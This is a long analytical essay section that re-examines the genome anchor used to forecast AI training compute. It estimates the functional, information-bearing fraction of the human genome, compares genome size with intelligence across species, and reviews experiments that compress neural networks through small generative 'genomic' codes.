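A genome compresses much better when the program has a similar one to refer to. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* compares programs that store the chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan genomes using the human one as a reference. But the size of such a file measures how much the two genomes differ. Engineers who want to build a mind don't have an ape's brain to start from, so they need the whole description.

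Compression also can't separate useful DNA from useless DNA. A random string of letters can't be compressed, so a dead repeat that has mutated freely for a hundred million years looks full of information, even though those mutations had no effect on how anybody's brain grew. For the genome anchor, we need to know how much of the sequence matters to the organism.

### How much of the genome has a function

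In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to map activity in the human genome, assigned a function to 80% of the genome. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) explain in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* that ENCODE counted any region where it had mapped one of several kinds of biochemical activity. For example, a cell might copy the region into RNA, or a protein that helps control genes might attach to it.

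Critics objected that such activity can happen without benefiting the organism. Evolutionary biologists usually call DNA functional only if some changes to it would be harmful, so that natural selection tends to remove them. This definition suits the genome anchor better because the anchor depends on how much selection had to specify. Counting 80% of the genome would lower the anchor's compute by only 15%, while counting 8% would cut it to about a seventh.

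Biologists compare the genomes of different species to find DNA that selection has protected. If a region has changed less than expected from mutation alone, it probably has a function. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) looked for regions with unusually few insertions and deletions in pairs of mammals. The more closely related the two species were, the more protected noncoding DNA they shared. (Noncoding DNA doesn't contain instructions for proteins, though it may control the genes that do.) Functional noncoding DNA is therefore gained and lost quickly in evolution, and comparisons between distant species miss the recent gains.

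The Zoonomia project later compared 240 placental mammals. A review of the evidence gives the project's estimate as 10.7% of the human genome, but *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, a companion Zoonomia paper, gives about 13%. Only 3.53% of the genome, or 101 million bases, passed the companion paper's strict test for individual bases. Biologists therefore have a better idea of how much DNA is functional than of which bases are.

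Comparing more primate genomes doesn't settle how much of the human genome is protected from change. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found that 3.1% of bases looked protected across primates, compared with 7.1% across mammals at the same threshold. Primates separated more recently, so their genomes have had less time to accumulate differences, which makes it harder to tell protected bases from those that are unchanged by chance.

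Selection can also be estimated from human genomes alone. Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so a region where people's variants are unusually rare is probably under selection now, whatever its history in other mammals. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used this pattern to estimate that 7 to 9% of mutations in noncoding DNA are harmful. Fewer than a fifth of these harmful mutations were in the most conserved 5% of noncoding sites. That is a good reason not to treat highly conserved bases as a complete list of functional ones, but the 7 to 9% total is close to the estimates from comparing species.

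ENCODE's latest atlas contains more than 92 million elements that control human genes, according to Agencia SINC's *Crean un mapa de más de 92 millones de elementos del ADN*. That would be one for every 33 base pairs of the genome. The map is much more detailed than before, but the number of elements doesn't indicate how many of their letters matter. Di and colleagues found that about 91% of mutations in active enhancers, the stretches of DNA where proteins gather to switch genes on, made no appreciable difference to fitness.

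### The argument from harmful mutations

Dan Graur, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Houston, tried to set an upper limit on the functional fraction of the genome without comparing species. Children are born with new mutations, which can do harm only if they hit functional DNA. If more of the genome is functional, each generation receives more harmful mutations, and people must have more children for enough of them to survive and reproduce.

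Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, calculated the number of children per person needed to keep the population constant:

F = 1 / (1 − 2μ)^n

Here F is fertility, μ is the rate of harmful mutations per functional site, and n is the number of functional sites. The formula does not include the severity of the mutations because milder mutations do less damage but persist longer before selection removes them, and these two effects cancel.

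With a harmful mutation rate of 4e-10 and a genome that is 15% functional, F is about 2.1, or just over four children per couple. Graur assumed that human populations could have sustained an F of at most 2, and so concluded that no more than 15% of the genome is functional. If 80% were functional, each couple would need about 102 children, of whom 100 would die or fail to reproduce.

This limit is less secure than it looks. The rate of 4e-10 assumes that only 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, which Graur presents as the lowest possible value. The paper's estimate from protein data is 40%. With that value and the same overall mutation rate, the formula limits functional DNA to about 1.4% of the genome, which is less than genes alone take up. Graur notes that any value above 20% gives a "clearly false" limit, and infers that very few mutations in functional DNA can be harmful.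 It seems at least as reasonable to infer that the formula is flawed.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues identified a possible flaw in Graur's formula, which compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations. No such person has ever existed. If 5% of the genome is functional and each harmful mutation lowers fitness by about 1%, the chance that a given person has none is about e^−320. They instead calculated the fitness of the fittest person likely to occur in a population of a billion. Even if the whole genome were functional, that person would need only 7.4 times the average fitness, or 1.9 times if mutations were a tenth as harmful. They also think Graur counted the two copies of each site as separate sites, which halves the limit.

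Other versions of the argument give different limits. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) starts from 70 to 150 new mutations per generation, of which people can sustain up to 10 harmful ones, and concludes that at most about 10% of the genome is functional. The university's announcement of Graur's result (Kever, *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*) gives an upper limit of 25%, with 10 to 15% as the likely range. None of these limits is strong evidence by itself. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues nevertheless considered many criticisms of ENCODE's 80% figure well founded, because comparisons between species also point to a low number and don't depend on assumptions about fertility.

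If 8.2 to 10.7% of the human genome is functional, that part contains 250 to 330 million base pairs. At two bits per base pair, it holds 63 to 82 megabytes of information.

### Why a functional base holds less than two bits

If two of the four letters would work equally well at a base, the base holds one bit instead of two, because selection only has to exclude the other two letters. In general, if k letters work, the base holds log2(4/k) bits, which is about 0.4 bits when three letters work and zero when all four do.

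In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) define the information in a genome as the amount by which selection narrows the range of possible outcomes, compared with evolution without selection. If the same population evolved again under identical conditions, the bases that selection controls would come out the same and the rest would differ. If selection fixes n bases completely and has no effect on the rest, the genome contains 2n bits. This measure is very nearly the quantity needed for the genome anchor.

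Most functional DNA can vary to some extent and still work. Three letters of a gene specify each amino acid in a protein, and for the amino acid glycine they are G, G and any third letter. Specifying glycine therefore takes four bits instead of six. Often the protein would also work with a different amino acid in the same position.

Regulatory DNA can vary in position as well as sequence and still work. Suppose a protein attaches to a site ten bases long, and each base is specified to one bit, for a total of ten bits. If the site would work equally well at any of 256 places near the gene, that freedom removes log2(256), or eight, of those bits, leaving two bits spread over the ten bases.

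Graur's figure of 40% allows a rough estimate for coding DNA. Each base can change in three ways. If 40% of changes are harmful, an average of 1.2 of them are, so 2.8 of the four letters work:

log2(4 / 2.8) ≈ 0.5 bits per base

That assumes every base is equally tolerant of change. At the other extreme, 40% of bases might allow only one letter while the rest allow any, which gives an average of 0.8 bits per base. If other functional DNA is similar, the functional part of the genome holds between 16 and 33 megabytes.

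The estimate by Di and colleagues doesn't need the same discount, because it counts harmful mutations and so already excludes harmless changes. If each harmful mutation in their 9% hit a base that allowed only one letter, noncoding DNA would hold about 67 megabytes. The true amount is probably well below that, because most of the harmful mutations they found in regulatory DNA are only slightly harmful, so selection makes them less common without reliably keeping them out.

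### What share concerns the brain

There doesn't seem to be a measurement, in bits, of how much of the genome's information is for the brain. The obvious way to start is to count how many of the 19,969 predicted protein-coding genes in the complete sequence are active in brain tissue. But a gene can be active there because every living cell needs it. Neurons have to copy DNA, burn sugar and repair their membranes, just as liver cells do, so the count would include most of the instructions a cell needs to stay alive.

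Counting only the genes that are active in the brain and almost nowhere else would instead give too low a total. Some of the proteins that carry electrical signals in neurons also do so in heart muscle, so the count would leave out their genes, though a brain couldn't work without them.

Gene counts also miss most of the functional DNA. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) puts genes at barely 2% of the genome, so at least three quarters of the functional DNA must lie outside them. A body's cell types use the same DNA but switch on different genes, so the information that makes a neuron different from a skin cell is probably mostly in the regulatory DNA.

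Counting the enhancers that are active only in the brain would be a better measure, because an enhancer often needs a combination of proteins found only in certain cells at certain times. But a gene can have many enhancers, and an enhancer can influence several genes. A protein that switches a gene on in one cell type may switch it off in another. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Quanta Magazine that "we don't know where all the enhancers are in the genome".

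Better data wouldn't fully settle how much of the genome to count, because that depends on the question. If we want everything required to grow a brain from a fertilised egg, nearly all of the functional genome counts, including the genes for a working heart. If we want to know how much longer the genome had to become to add a brain to an animal that already had the rest of its body, the genes the brain shares with the rest of the body don't count, which leaves only the extra regulatory DNA and a limited number of new proteins.

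For the genome anchor, the smaller quantity seems more relevant. Engineers don't need instructions for burning sugar, since computers have power supplies. But they can't leave out everything that neurons share with other cells, because some shared proteins help determine how a neuron responds to its inputs, and an artificial network would need some equivalent.

Kurzweil assigned half of the compressed genome to the brain without measuring it. A range of 10% to 100% seems fair for now, though the lower end is a guess and the upper end is certainly too high for an engineer's purposes. Applying this range to the 16 to 33 megabytes of functional information gives 1.6 to 33 megabytes for the brain.

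### How fast selection can add information

We can also estimate the total by asking how much information natural selection could have put into the genome in the time available. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (2024), Motoo Kimura was one of the first population geneticists to treat selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment. He did so in a 1961 paper. In 1995, Robert Worden proposed a "speed limit for evolution".

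Both derived strict limits from the fact that selection works through differences in how many offspring individuals have. If the fittest members of a population expect twice the average number of offspring, selection has at most one bit of influence per generation, equivalent to choosing which half of the population reproduces. On the strict view, the genome can't gain information faster than that.

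Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago. At one generation a year and one bit per generation, selection could have added 6e8 bits, or 75 megabytes, since then. That is more than twice the 33 megabytes at the top of the estimate for functional DNA, so the estimate fits within even this strict limit. But it is only a tenth of the raw genome, so selection could not have chosen all 6e9 of the genome's bits in that time at this rate.

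Selection can also maintain only a limited amount of information, because mutation constantly damages the genome. In early models, selection could protect only about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is now the overall mutation rate per base. With a human rate of 1.2e-8, this comes to 83 million sites, or 21 megabytes at two bits each. Yudkowsky argued for a bound of this kind in 2007.

Later work showed that sexual reproduction can get around these limits. In a species that reproduces by cloning, a good mutation stays with any bad ones in the same genome, so selection has to keep or discard them together. Sex shuffles the parents' DNA into new combinations, a process called recombination, so selection can act on each mutation more or less separately. The physicist David MacKay used this to show that a population with recombination can gain information faster than one without it.

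Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit:

Information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and C is the cost of selection in bits, which measures how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are. The constant k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. For a sexual population of 10,000, this limit is 20,000 times higher than the older one.

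The older limits came from models that left out chance, so selection alone had to spread a new mutation through the whole population. In a real population, mutations often spread or disappear by chance. Weak selection only has to change the odds slightly, and it can do this for a huge number of mutations at once. Strong selection gains more information from each mutation, but the gain is small relative to the extra selection required, because much of that selection only makes the mutation spread faster, which adds no information.

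Hledík and colleagues also simulated this in a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genetic sites each. Every site had two possible variants, one very slightly better than the other. Selection barely changed the variant frequencies at any one site, and each site held only 0.088 bits of information. Together the sites held 88 bits, and the population as a whole was very different from one that had evolved without selection.

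Under the new limit, a population of 10,000 with a modest cost of 0.03 bits could gain 600 bits per generation. In a million generations it would gain 600 million bits, or a tenth of the genome, which would take 600 million generations at one bit per generation. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and therefore costly, and because changing conditions would have undone earlier progress. Weak selection also loosens the limit on maintaining information so much that, for a typical species, genome length is the tighter limit.

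These limits only mildly support the estimate of 16 to 33 megabytes. The strict ones would have supported it well, but they don't apply to species that reproduce sexually, and the limits that do apply would permit a much larger number. The simulation suggests that the estimate could even be too low, because DNA with no detectable sign of selection might still hold a lot of information if selection favours some of its letters very slightly. If the 2.7 billion base pairs outside the functional fraction held 0.05 bits each, they would add 17 megabytes.

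### From the raw genome to the brain

The table shows how the anchor changes when each estimate replaces Cotra's 7.5e8 parameters. The calculation still uses one parameter per byte, and compute is proportional to P^0.8, as in the report's formula.

| What is counted | Megabytes | Compute compared with the anchor | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figure | 750 | 1 | 3e33 |
| Every base pair in the 2022 sequence | 764 | 1.01 | 3e33 |
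| The same, without repeats | 351 | 0.55 | 1.6e33 |
| Functional DNA only (8.2–10.7%), at two bits per base | 63–82 | 0.14–0.17 | 4e32–5e32 |
| Functional DNA at 0.5–0.8 bits per base | 16–33 | 0.05–0.08 | 1.4e32–2.4e32 |
| The brain's share of that (10–100%) | 1.6–33 | 0.007–0.08 | 2e31–2.4e32 |

The full accounting lowers the median by a factor of between 12 and 140. Removing nonfunctional DNA lowers it by a factor of six or seven, the best supported of the large reductions. The brain's share could matter almost as much, but nobody has good evidence for how large that share is. Slightly favoured letters could raise the top of the range to 50 megabytes, which would increase compute at that end by about 40%. All these values remain within the range Cotra allowed for the parameter count, which went down to 750,000.

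The effect is larger on the long-horizon data reading, where each byte stands for one training example lasting 5.5 subjective years. At 33 megabytes, those examples would take about 5.6e31 FLOP, nearly nine times as much as the network's quick training. At 1.6 megabytes, they would take about 2.7e30 FLOP, less than half as much as the quick training. The genome would then hardly constrain the total, and the forecast would be close to one based on short-horizon training being enough.

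## Whether genome size goes with intelligence across species

Animals with more DNA don't tend to be more intelligent, as they should if the number of bytes in a genome measured how many parameters a mind needs. The South American lungfish has about 30 times as much DNA as a person. At one parameter per byte, its genome would correspond to 2.3e10 parameters, and a model that size would need about 15 times as many data points as one based on the human genome.

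### The C-value enigma

A species' C-value is the amount of DNA in one of its eggs or sperm, which for most animals means one complete set of chromosomes. By the middle of the twentieth century, biologists had noticed that C-values bear little relation to how complicated an organism is, which they called the C-value paradox and later the C-value enigma. *The Case for Junk DNA* puts the range at 7,000-fold or more among animals and 350-fold among vertebrates. All of the more than 200 salamander genomes that biologists had measured by 2014 were between four and 35 times the size of the human genome, so the variation isn't due to a few unusual species. Even fruit fly species in the same genus can differ more than twofold in genome size, with no evidence of a similar difference in their number of genes, according to *Chromatin diminution as a tool to study some biological problems*.

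Most of the enigma now has an explanation, the largest part of which is transposable elements that copy themselves. *The genomes of all lungfish inform on genome expansion and tetrapod evolution* (Schartl, Woltering and colleagues, 2024) reports a sequence of the South American lungfish genome, which has about 91 billion base pairs. Eighteen of its 19 chromosomes are each longer than the whole human genome. Over the past 100 million years, it has grown by the equivalent of a human genome every 10 million years, mostly through transposable elements, some of which are still active. Animals normally silence these elements with short pieces of RNA, but in this lungfish most of those pieces seem to be degraded.

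Some organisms also carry extra copies of whole chromosome sets, a condition called polyploidy. The largest genome on record belongs to *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a fork fern from New Caledonia. Fernández, Amice and colleagues (2024) measured it at 160.45 billion base pairs in *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes*. *Evolution of genome space occupation in ferns* lists 147 billion for a close relative, but no more than 37 billion for a single basic set of chromosomes in any fern, so the relative must have at least four basic sets in each spore. Polyploidy can't fully explain such large genomes, though, because a basic set of 37 billion base pairs is still twelve times the size of the human genome.

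Surplus DNA can pile up like this because it does too little harm for selection to remove it. A slightly harmful mutation spreads or disappears mostly by chance if its effect on reproduction is smaller than one divided by the effective population size. The effective population size is roughly the number of individuals that contribute to later generations, and for humans it has historically been about 10,000. So selection can hardly act on an extra piece of DNA between two genes if it reduces a person's expected number of children by less than one part in 10,000.

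### The onion test

T. Ryan Gregory, a biologist at the University of Guelph, used the enigma to test claims that most DNA has a function. In his onion test, anyone who proposes a function for all noncoding DNA has to explain why an onion needs about five times as much of it as a human does.

Polyploidy doesn't explain the onion's large genome, because the onion has the usual two sets of chromosomes. Finkers, van Kaauwen and colleagues (2021), in *Insights from the first genome assembly of Onion (Allium cepa)*, identified 72.4% of the genome as repeats. Earlier work had suggested 95%, and they think much of the rest is old repeats that have mutated beyond recognition. The test is even harder to pass because genome sizes vary so much within the onion's genus, *Allium*, which also includes garlic and chives. They range from 7.4 to 72.9 billion base pairs, according to *A Deep Dive into Allium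 Satellite DNAs*.

The South American lungfish's genome is around 240 times larger than the pufferfish's, which is about an eighth the size of the human genome. Yet nobody thinks a lungfish's brain takes 240 times as much information to specify as a pufferfish's. A defender of the genome anchor could reasonably dismiss the onion comparison because onions have no brains, but that reply doesn't apply to these fish.

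### Nine species compared

The table includes some animals with unusually capable brains. The octopus figures come from *The octopus genome and the evolution of cephalopod neural and morphological novelties* (Albertin, Simakov and colleagues, 2015). *Bird brains* reports that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and *Investigation of the activity of transposable elements* mentions that birds have small genomes. The human neuron count appears in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. The pufferfish gene count is for one species, *Takifugu flavidus*, and comes from a comparison of 20 fish in *Whole-Genome Sequencing Analyses Reveal the Whip-like Tail Formation, Innate Immune Evolution*.

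| Species | Base pairs (billions) | Protein-coding genes | Neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork fern | 160 | – | none | Fernández and colleagues |
| South American lungfish | 91 | 19,777 | – | Schartl and colleagues |
| Onion | 16 | about 47,000 | none | Finkers and colleagues |
| Human | 3.05 | 19,969 | 86 billion | Complete human sequence (2022); *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* |
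| Mouse | about the same as human | – | roughly 80 million | Cotra; Albertin and colleagues |
| Octopus | 2.7 | 33,638 | nearly 500 million | Albertin and colleagues |
| Crow | small for a vertebrate | – | about twice as many as a primate with a similar-sized brain | *Investigation of the activity of transposable elements*; *Bird brains* |
| Pufferfish | about 0.4 | 29,408 | – | *The Case for Junk DNA*; *Whole-Genome Sequencing Analyses* |
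| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 0.1 | about the same as human | 302 | Standard textbook figures |

Mice, octopuses and people have similar amounts of DNA, but people have about a thousand times as many neurons as mice. Crows are intelligent despite having much less DNA than any of them.

There are hints of a relationship at the lower end. The worm has the smallest genome in the table and by far the smallest nervous system of the animals. The octopus genome was also several times larger than those of the other molluscs sequenced by 2015, and octopuses are much more intelligent than limpets or oysters. But nearly 45% of the assembled octopus genome consists of repeats, including the remains of two bursts of transposable element activity about 25 and 56 million years ago.

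### Counting genes or functional DNA instead

The number of genes doesn't track intelligence across species either. Counting only genes leaves out the surplus DNA and solves the lungfish problem, since the lungfish has about as many protein-coding genes as a human. But the worm also has about as many as a human, the octopus and the pufferfish have many more, and the onion has more than twice as many.

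Gene counts also depend on what researchers accept as a gene. Software found 540,925 possible genes in the onion genome. About 86,000 of these resembled known proteins, and 47,066 matched RNA from the plant's tissues closely enough to suggest that cells use them. Many of the others are probably broken copies of genes.

A gene count also doesn't measure how cells use their genes. A cell can cut and join the RNA copy of one gene in several ways to make different proteins. Octopuses edit a lot of their RNA after copying it, especially in neural tissue. So two animals with the same number of genes can have very different amounts of genetic instruction.

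Perhaps only the genes that build nervous systems should count. Albertin and colleagues found one striking case among these. The octopus has 168 genes for protocadherins, proteins on the surface of cells that help neurons form the right connections, while a limpet, an oyster and a marine worm have between 17 and 25. The same family expanded independently in vertebrates, so it may well help build large nervous systems. But humans have only 58 of these genes, about a third as many as an octopus, though vertebrates get extra variety by splicing them. The gene families for sending signals between neurons are not systematically larger in vertebrates than in octopuses or their relatives, and overall the octopus's gene families are broadly similar to the limpet's.

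Functional DNA is a better measure than total genome size, as it is for the anchor itself. The pufferfish genome has about 380 million base pairs, not much more than the 250 to 330 million that seem to be functional in humans, and it is enough to build a complete vertebrate with a brain. Vertebrates may therefore have fairly similar amounts of functional DNA.

That would remove the absurd cases, but it wouldn't rank species by intelligence. It is also hard to test. Comparing humans and mice gives one total for the DNA that selection has protected in both, so the comparison can't show whether the human genome holds more instructions for a brain.

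### What does go with intelligence

Neuron counts track intelligence across species better than genome size does. Primates have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size, and birds' high neuron counts help explain how ravens, with much smaller brains, can match great apes on many tests of cognition. According to *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods*, an octopus has about as many neurons as a medium-sized mammal such as a ferret. Octopuses can solve complex problems and learn by watching others.

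Even so, neuron counts are an unreliable guide to intelligence. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that their correlation with cognitive performance is too noisy to infer an animal's behaviour from them, particularly when comparing distant relatives with different body sizes and brain layouts. How the neurons are connected presumably matters too.

A genome doesn't have to grow much to produce more neurons. Each extra round of division doubles the number of cells that produce neurons, and it takes about ten doublings to go from a mouse's 80 million neurons to a human's 86 billion. A human brain is not simply an enlarged mouse brain, but a small change in the timing of cell division could have a large effect on brain size. This fits Cotra's decision to give her mouse-genome model as many parameters as the human one.

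### Humans and chimpanzees

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people can do many things that chimpanzees can't. The usual estimate, from the first draft of the chimpanzee genome in 2005, is that the two species' genomes differ at about 35 million single bases, a little over 1% of the bases that line up between them.

In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) found much more divergence than earlier comparisons had. They sequenced six species (chimpanzee, bonobo, gorilla, two orangutans and the siamang, a gibbon), including repetitive regions that older methods couldn't read. Depending on which apes they compared, between 12.5% and 27.3% of the genome didn't line up one-to-one. This doesn't mean that a chimpanzee's genetic instructions differ from a human's by that much, because many of the unmatched regions are fast-changing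 repeats, and some of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of aligning repeats.

The human genome isn't longer than those of other apes, either. Yoo and colleagues assembled two sets of chromosomes for each ape, and in every species the longer set exceeds the 3.05 billion base pairs of the complete human sequence. The gorilla's is 16% longer. Humans also don't have an unusually large amount of recently duplicated DNA. About 42 million base pairs of large duplications are specific to humans, compared with about 70 million in gorillas and 100 million in orangutans.

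The list of promising differences is much shorter. Six of 19,244 primate genes appear to be largely restricted to humans. Yoo and colleagues also found 3,268 regions that changed unusually quickly on the human branch, more than twice as many as older genomes had revealed. One of them is in a gene that is less active in certain human motor neurons than in a macaque's, and is also less active in the neurons songbirds use to sing. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* refines the list using seven more sets of human chromosomes, because a base that varies from person to person isn't a fixed difference between species.

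Experimental evidence links only four of the gene families that expanded in humans to the growth of the frontal cortex: *NOTCH2NL*, *SRGAP2C*, *ARHGAP11* and *TBC1D3*. Yoo and colleagues see such duplications as a challenge to the common view that apes differ mainly through subtle changes in regulatory DNA. The number of changes that mattered is probably much larger than four, because a duplicated gene with a strong effect is far easier to find and test than a thousand regulatory changes with tiny effects.

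Limits on the speed of selection give widely different estimates of how much information selection could have added to the human genome since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The split happened between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. At the strict rate of one bit per generation, selection could have added only 30 kilobytes since then. At the 600 bits per generation that the more general limit allows for a sexual population of 10,000, it could have added 18 megabytes, about the same as the low estimate for all the functional information in the genome.

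### Scaling up a design or bounding a search

Great apes and humans have genomes of almost the same length and very different abilities, so once an animal has a good enough design, it can become much more intelligent without a longer description. This partly supports the inference that a few changes scaled up a design apes already had, and that the number of parameters therefore doesn't limit ability. But we don't know that the changes were few, or that they mostly added neurons and left the design alone. The comparison also starts from an ape, whose genome already contained the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection on brains. An AI developer has to find the whole design, and the comparison doesn't show how short a description of an ape's brain could be.

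The other inference is that genome size only puts an upper limit on how much a search has to specify, and was never supposed to rank species. For a human brain, that limit is 750 megabytes of DNA, however much DNA a lungfish has. But a valid limit can still be very loose. The lungfish's 23 gigabytes are also enough to build a lungfish, but nearly all of that DNA could probably be different without affecting its brain.

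The species data fit this second inference better, but they count against using the limit as a central estimate. If humans had the same brains but as much surplus DNA as a lungfish, the anchor's median would rise from 3e33 to about 4.6e34 FLOP. With a genome as compact as a pufferfish's, it would fall to about 6e32 FLOP. The estimated compute needed to build the same mind would differ eightyfold, depending entirely on how well our ancestors kept transposable elements under control.

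## Whether a small code can specify a large working network

Even if researchers knew exactly how many bytes of the genome are useful, the architecture reading would hold only if they could find a code of about that length that generates a network as capable as a brain. A human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, but the genome holds at most 6e9 bits, so a code with just one bit per synapse would be at least 16,000 times too long to fit.

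The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has more than enough capacity to specify which of its neurons connect. It has about 1e8 base pairs, which can hold up to 2e8 bits, and the worm has only 302 neurons. A table recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others would take about 91,000 bits, less than a two-thousandth of the genome's capacity.

In 2019 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, named the shortage in larger animals the "genomic bottleneck". Listing only the connections that exist, instead of every possible pair, doesn't remove it. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that such a list would take about 260 terabytes for the cortex, nearly 350,000 times what the human genome can hold. (Zador is one of the team.)

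The genome must therefore hold wiring rules. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size in one sentence. Simple rules like this can produce the repeated modules of the retina, but they don't explain how a spider builds a web soon after birth or why rats innately fear the smell of foxes. The team wanted to know whether a short code could specify a network capable of such complex behaviour.

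### A small network that generates a large one

Their method uses two networks. The large p-network (for "phenotype") performs a task such as recognising digits, and the small g-network (for "genomic") generates the p-network's weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of binary digits. The researchers feed the labels of two neurons into the g-network, which outputs the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every connection fills in the whole p-network. Only the g-network's parameters count as the genome.

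The binary digits in a neuron's label represent the molecules on a cell's surface that help growing neurons find the right partners. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a digit that marks whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. Neurons that handle neighbouring parts of an image have similar labels, so the g-network can learn rules that depend on distance.

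Labels stay short even in very large networks, because each of N neurons needs only about log2(N) binary digits. For the brain's 86 billion neurons, that is 37 digits each. HyperNetworks, an earlier method David Ha and colleagues published in 2016, also uses one network to generate another's weights, but Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that it must store at least one number per neuron. For a human brain, that is more numbers than the genome has bits. Short labels don't guarantee a short code, because the g-network must also be big enough to represent the wiring rule, and nobody knows how big that is for a brain.

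Training alternates between the two networks. The researchers give the p-network random weights and train it briefly on the task by ordinary gradient descent. They then train the g-network to reproduce the new weights from the labels. The g-network is too small to reproduce them exactly, so it generates a simplified version, which becomes the p-network's starting point for the next round. For the image tasks, they ran 500 rounds.

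The aim is to minimise:

J = E0(G) + λ × H(G)

E0(G) is the error of the p-network that the g-network G generates, before any further training. H(G) is the complexity of the code, which the team measured by its number of parameters, and λ sets how much weight complexity gets relative to accuracy. In practice, the team chose a size for the g-network and minimised the error at that size.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Performance before further training | Performance of an ordinary trained network |
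|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 1.37 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 1.37 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running body | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

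Random guessing gets 10% on either image task. When the team shuffled the weights the g-network had generated for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level. The arrangement of the weights therefore mattered, not just their typical size. The team also reports strong compression on two larger image collections, ImageNet and Caltech-256.

Compression sometimes improved behaviour. Ordinary training often taught the HalfCheetah to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned nearly as much reward as running, while the compressed networks only ran. After the researchers raised gravity by 50%, networks generated by the g-network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. Networks with exact copies of the ordinary trained weights took much longer to recover, because their tricks no longer worked.

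Results on new image tasks were mixed. When a g-network trained on digits was used for recognising clothes, its p-network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights. When a g-network trained on the colour photos was used for reading house numbers, its p-network learned as quickly as an exact copy of the photo network, though the g-network had 92 times fewer parameters. When the team transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, while the exact copy took 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

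On the original photo task, compression gave the p-network a head start but didn't make it learn any faster from there.

### Searching for the code directly

Compressing a trained network proves that a short code for it exists. The genome anchor's compute estimate also requires that training find the code directly, and that the number of examples needed depend on the length of the code rather than the size of the network it generates.

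The genomic bottleneck experiment falls somewhere in between. The g-network influences the search by generating the weights each round starts from, but ordinary training of the full-sized p-network discovers the improvements. The nine-layer photo network couldn't start from the code, because random g-networks generated p-networks in which every neuron output zero, and gradient descent couldn't improve them. The team had to let ordinary training set almost all the weights at first and phase in the g-networks over the first few dozen rounds.

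Researchers who evolve neural networks have been searching directly for short codes for much longer. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) explains that in the older method NEAT, each gene specifies one connection. Its successor HyperNEAT places the neurons at fixed coordinates and evolves a small network that takes the coordinates of two neurons and outputs the weight between them. This is an indirect encoding, a short description from which a rule generates a larger network. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) used it to produce networks with over eight million connections for a simple visual task.

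Another method compresses the table of weights roughly as JPEG compresses a picture. Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2012), in *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution*, describe a network by the strengths of a set of wave patterns that add up to the full table of weights. Leaving out the finest waves shortens the code, and this works if neighbouring weights tend to be similar. Koutník, Cuccu and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS*, evolved networks with over a million weights to drive a simulated racing car from video images. According to cybertronai's *torcs-vision-evolution*, a later reconstruction of this work, the search adjusted only a few hundred numbers. Evolution found this short code without a trained network to compress.

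Gradient descent can do this too. In Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, each neuron uses several artificial genes to different degrees, and a table records how strongly each pair of genes encourages a connection:

W = X × O × Xᵀ

W is the table of weights, X lists how much each neuron uses each gene, and O contains the effects of pairs of genes. At every training step, the program generates W from X and O, measures the error, adjusts them to reduce it, and discards W. In a more compact version, the neurons sit on a grid and each gene's activity fades with distance from a centre. The code then stores three numbers per gene for each layer, however many neurons the layer has.

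The compact version classified handwritten digits with over 80% accuracy, using about 156 parameters to generate 622,000 weights, a compression of roughly 4,000-fold. Regenerating the weights at every step added little to the training time, which averaged 97 seconds, compared with 89 for an ordinary network.

Such a network performs about 8,000 FLOP per parameter for each image, compared with between 1 and 100 for ordinary networks. The architecture reading requires over a million. Small models like this exist and gradient descent can train them, though Cotra was right that nobody was building large ones.

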